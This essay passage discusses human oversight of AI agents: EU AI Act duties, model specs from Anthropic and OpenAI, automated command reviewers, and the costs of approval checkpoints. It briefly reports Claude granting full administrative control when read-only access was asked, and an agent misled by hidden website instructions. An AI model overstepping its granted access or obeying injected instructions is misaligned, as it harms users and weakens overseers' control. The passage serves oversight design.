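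These duties don't apply yet. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the original start date of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

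### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
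- stop the system, through a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires the system to wait for a person's approval. A provider might satisfy it with a good monitoring screen and a stop button, which would do little to prevent a mistaken rejection email that is sent within a second. However, Article 14 also requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which may well mean an approval checkpoint for an agent that acts quickly.

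Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in how to use language models critically, and wrong advice still misled them.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database, has a stricter rule. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This approval checkpoint applies however experienced the operator is. EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

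A second reviewer helps most when both reviewers are good. Suppose two experts each catch 60% of wrong matches and err independently. Together they would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and catch 84%. Two novices who each catch 10% would together catch only 19%. At the costs in the $500 example, the second expert prevents another $2.40 of expected loss for $2 of time, while the second novice prevents only another $0.90.

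Real reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, as Anthropic's testers and its automated reviewer did. The word "separately" in the law should help a little, because a person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed a match may go along with it.

### Fitting the reviewer to the checkpoint

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The product manager would lack the competence if the job were to check database commands, and the junior accountant who spots a wrong payment would lack the authority. The article doesn't define support, but a reviewer with two seconds per decision probably doesn't get enough.

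A deployer under the AI Act starts with a system that needs oversight and has to find people fit to provide it. An adaptive product such as Hedwig does roughly the reverse, adjusting how often it stops to suit the developer already using it. The contrast is only partial, because Article 14 also calls on providers to supply suitable interface tools and consider the context of use.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch, or specifies a test of competence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that's enough. A chart can show who has authority, but it gives very little evidence of whether a recruiter would notice that an agent had rejected a qualified applicant.

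The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether the oversight works. A checklist might record that the recruiter attended a course. A study could mix fictitious, wrongly rejected applicants in with the real ones and count how many of those rejections she reversed. The study would provide much better evidence, but a small firm may not be able to afford one for every reviewer.

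Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs include the time of each approval, an inspector could see that someone approved 3,000 rejections at two seconds each, which would be a reason to investigate.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including when a model should check with the user unprompted. These documents guide training, but they can't force a model to stop. Anthropic admits in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals. OpenAI's Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the company's Model Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. A designer who needs a guaranteed stop before a payment should therefore build it into the software.

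Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but it favors rules when "the costs of errors are severe enough that predictability and evaluability become critical", which seems to fit a permanent deletion or a large payment. For ordinary work, it wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

The constitution also covers the scope of a task. For example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The user then decides whether to widen the job. This is a sensible way to avoid overreach without stopping work, because Claude can finish the original repair before the user replies.

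OpenAI takes a similar approach to vague instructions. It expects an agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects" (*Our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026). For the Lisbon trip, the agent might choose an aisle seat without asking but take more care over the payment.

In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) separates mistakes about the goal from mistakes in carrying it out. An agent might pursue the wrong goal because a website contained hidden instructions. OpenAI's remedies for mistakes about the goal include asking clarifying questions. An agent can also understand the goal but get a medication dose wrong. For errors like this, OpenAI recommends avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and limiting side effects.

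The separation helps in deciding whom to ask, because nearly every user can answer a clarifying question but only some can check whether a dose is correct.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes. This could matter when a user insists that last night's backup worked but the agent has no evidence that it did.

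### Users who say they are experts

A model usually can't check whether someone is a nurse or a database engineer. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to treat a user like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted adult member of the public". An operator, Anthropic's term for a business that builds a product on Claude, can instruct Claude to trust users more. Anthropic gives the example "Trust the user's claims about their occupation and adjust your responses appropriately." An operator can't give users more trust than it has itself.

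This leaves the decision to someone who may have evidence of who the user is. A hospital that issues staff logins knows who its nurses are, whereas the operator of a public app has only what people type. But the hospital would be confirming only an occupation, and a nurse may be no better than anyone else at judging a shell command.

Anthropic also asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". On that principle, the traveller can risk her own £418 without proving that she understands airline fares.

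### Rules that hold for every user

Some products set their checkpoints based on what the agent is doing and where. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. An agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings.

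Studio's agents must also ask before they submit a workflow, which sends jobs to the shared machines. They must ask even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The jobs run under the user's account, so the facility can trace them to her and the agent gains no access that she doesn't have.

Thareja and colleagues plan to relax these rules only for types of action that have proved reliable. After a failed run, Studio records whether the user asked the assistant for help and whether a later run finished, then asks the user whether the suggestion fixed the problem. With enough answers, the facility might let agents resubmit repaired workflows without approval. This change would apply to all users at once, because the evidence concerns the agent's reliability, not any user's skill.

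There was no feedback data to evaluate when the paper was written. Studio's users so far are mainly its developers and collaborators who already know the workflow software, so its rules have had little testing with novices.

Some fixed rules in Claude Code block an action instead of asking about it. Anthropic designed the tool's automated reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave automated review or run the command herself. Administrators can add their own bans, which hold even if someone in the organisation asks for an exception.

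A rule that doesn't depend on who the user is can still depend on the circumstances. Claude Code's reviewer checks for unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them, and checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before an upload. The same command can therefore be allowed in one project and blocked in another, whether the user is a beginner or an expert.

Anthropic gives an example from its own staff, who are presumably better than most people at judging an agent's commands. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer caught the mismatch by comparing the request with the action, so it didn't need to know how skilled the employee was.

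For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends "reviewing Claude's actions yourself". Its testers caught few dangerous commands, but they did refuse six of the 1,053 commands that the reviewer had let through. If a review costs $2 and 2% of actions are wrong, a human check with that small benefit pays for itself once the possible loss is above about $17,500, an amount that a serious production failure can easily exceed.

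Anthropic's advice works far better for an expert than for a product manager. If an expert caught 60% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, her check would be worth its cost when about $1,500 or more was at stake. Both get the same advice, and a product manager who follows it may feel safer than he is.

### The case for asking everyone at the same points

Fixed checkpoints are predictable. A scientist who starts using Studio on Monday can learn that every submission needs her approval, and that will still be true on Friday after she has approved thirty. With a learned threshold, she might go to lunch expecting the agent to ask before it runs any jobs, and return to find them running.

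Fixed checkpoints are also easier to audit, and users can't get past them by claiming to be experts. If every payment over £100 needs approval, an auditor can list those payments and look for any that weren't approved. If the threshold depends on each user's history, the auditor has to work out what the software had inferred about the user at the time. Anthropic similarly argues in its constitution that clear rules make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate.

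A company also doesn't have to profile anyone. It can require approval before every message to a customer without recording which employees review carelessly or labeling any of them a "novice".

A rule that requires approval is weak when the approver can't judge the proposed action. Suppose a company requires approval for every change to live data, and a product manager approves his agent's command to mark 80,000 orders as shipped. He catches so few bad commands that the check may not be worth even his own time. An audit would then make matters worse, because the log would show the required approval.

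How serious this is depends on what the user has to decide. A fixed confirmation before a purchase or a message can work for almost anyone, since the user knows whether she wants a hire car or wants her boss to get that email. A scientist who can't follow a repair to old Linux software can still decide whether the repaired workflow is worth another run on the shared machines.

### Sending the question to someone qualified

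The company can keep the rule and the checkpoint's placement but change who reviews the request. When the manager's agent proposes a change to live data, the request could go to a database engineer. The company would need a list of who can judge which kinds of action, but it wouldn't need to track the manager's behavior.

The manager should still take part in the approval, because the engineer may not know what he intended. He can confirm that about 40 orders left the warehouse today, and she can judge whether the command changes only those orders. The AI Act's two-person check allows a similar arrangement. In the explanatory text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can come from different organisations, and one can be the person operating the system.

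An engineer who hasn't followed the task also needs to see more than the manager would, because she can't fully apply her skill to the command alone. In the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused more bad requests when they could see the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps.

A single reviewer could quickly get more requests than she can read carefully. Suppose 50 employees run agents that each take 500 actions a day, and 0.8% of those actions are irreversible, as Claude estimated for the actions in Anthropic's records. If each irreversible action needs approval, that makes 200 requests a day. If a reviewer can read 25 carefully, the company needs eight reviewers. An automated reviewer could approve the obvious cases first and perhaps leave 20 for one engineer, but she would never see the actions it approved by mistake.

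The company also has to know who is qualified, and people may overstate their skills. Suppose real experts catch 60% of errors, everyone else catches 10%, and each request costs $5 in time and delay. With $500 at stake and a 2% error rate, sending requests to self-described experts pays only if more than four in five are telling the truth. With $1,000 at stake, it pays if more than three in ten are. For larger losses, the company would do better to check job records or test reviewers with planted errors.

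A person using an agent at home usually has no colleague to ask. The traveller can answer questions about what she wants, but she has nobody to tell her whether a fare is refundable. Her agent could have an automated reviewer check its claim against the airline's terms, or choose a fare that she can cancel within a day.
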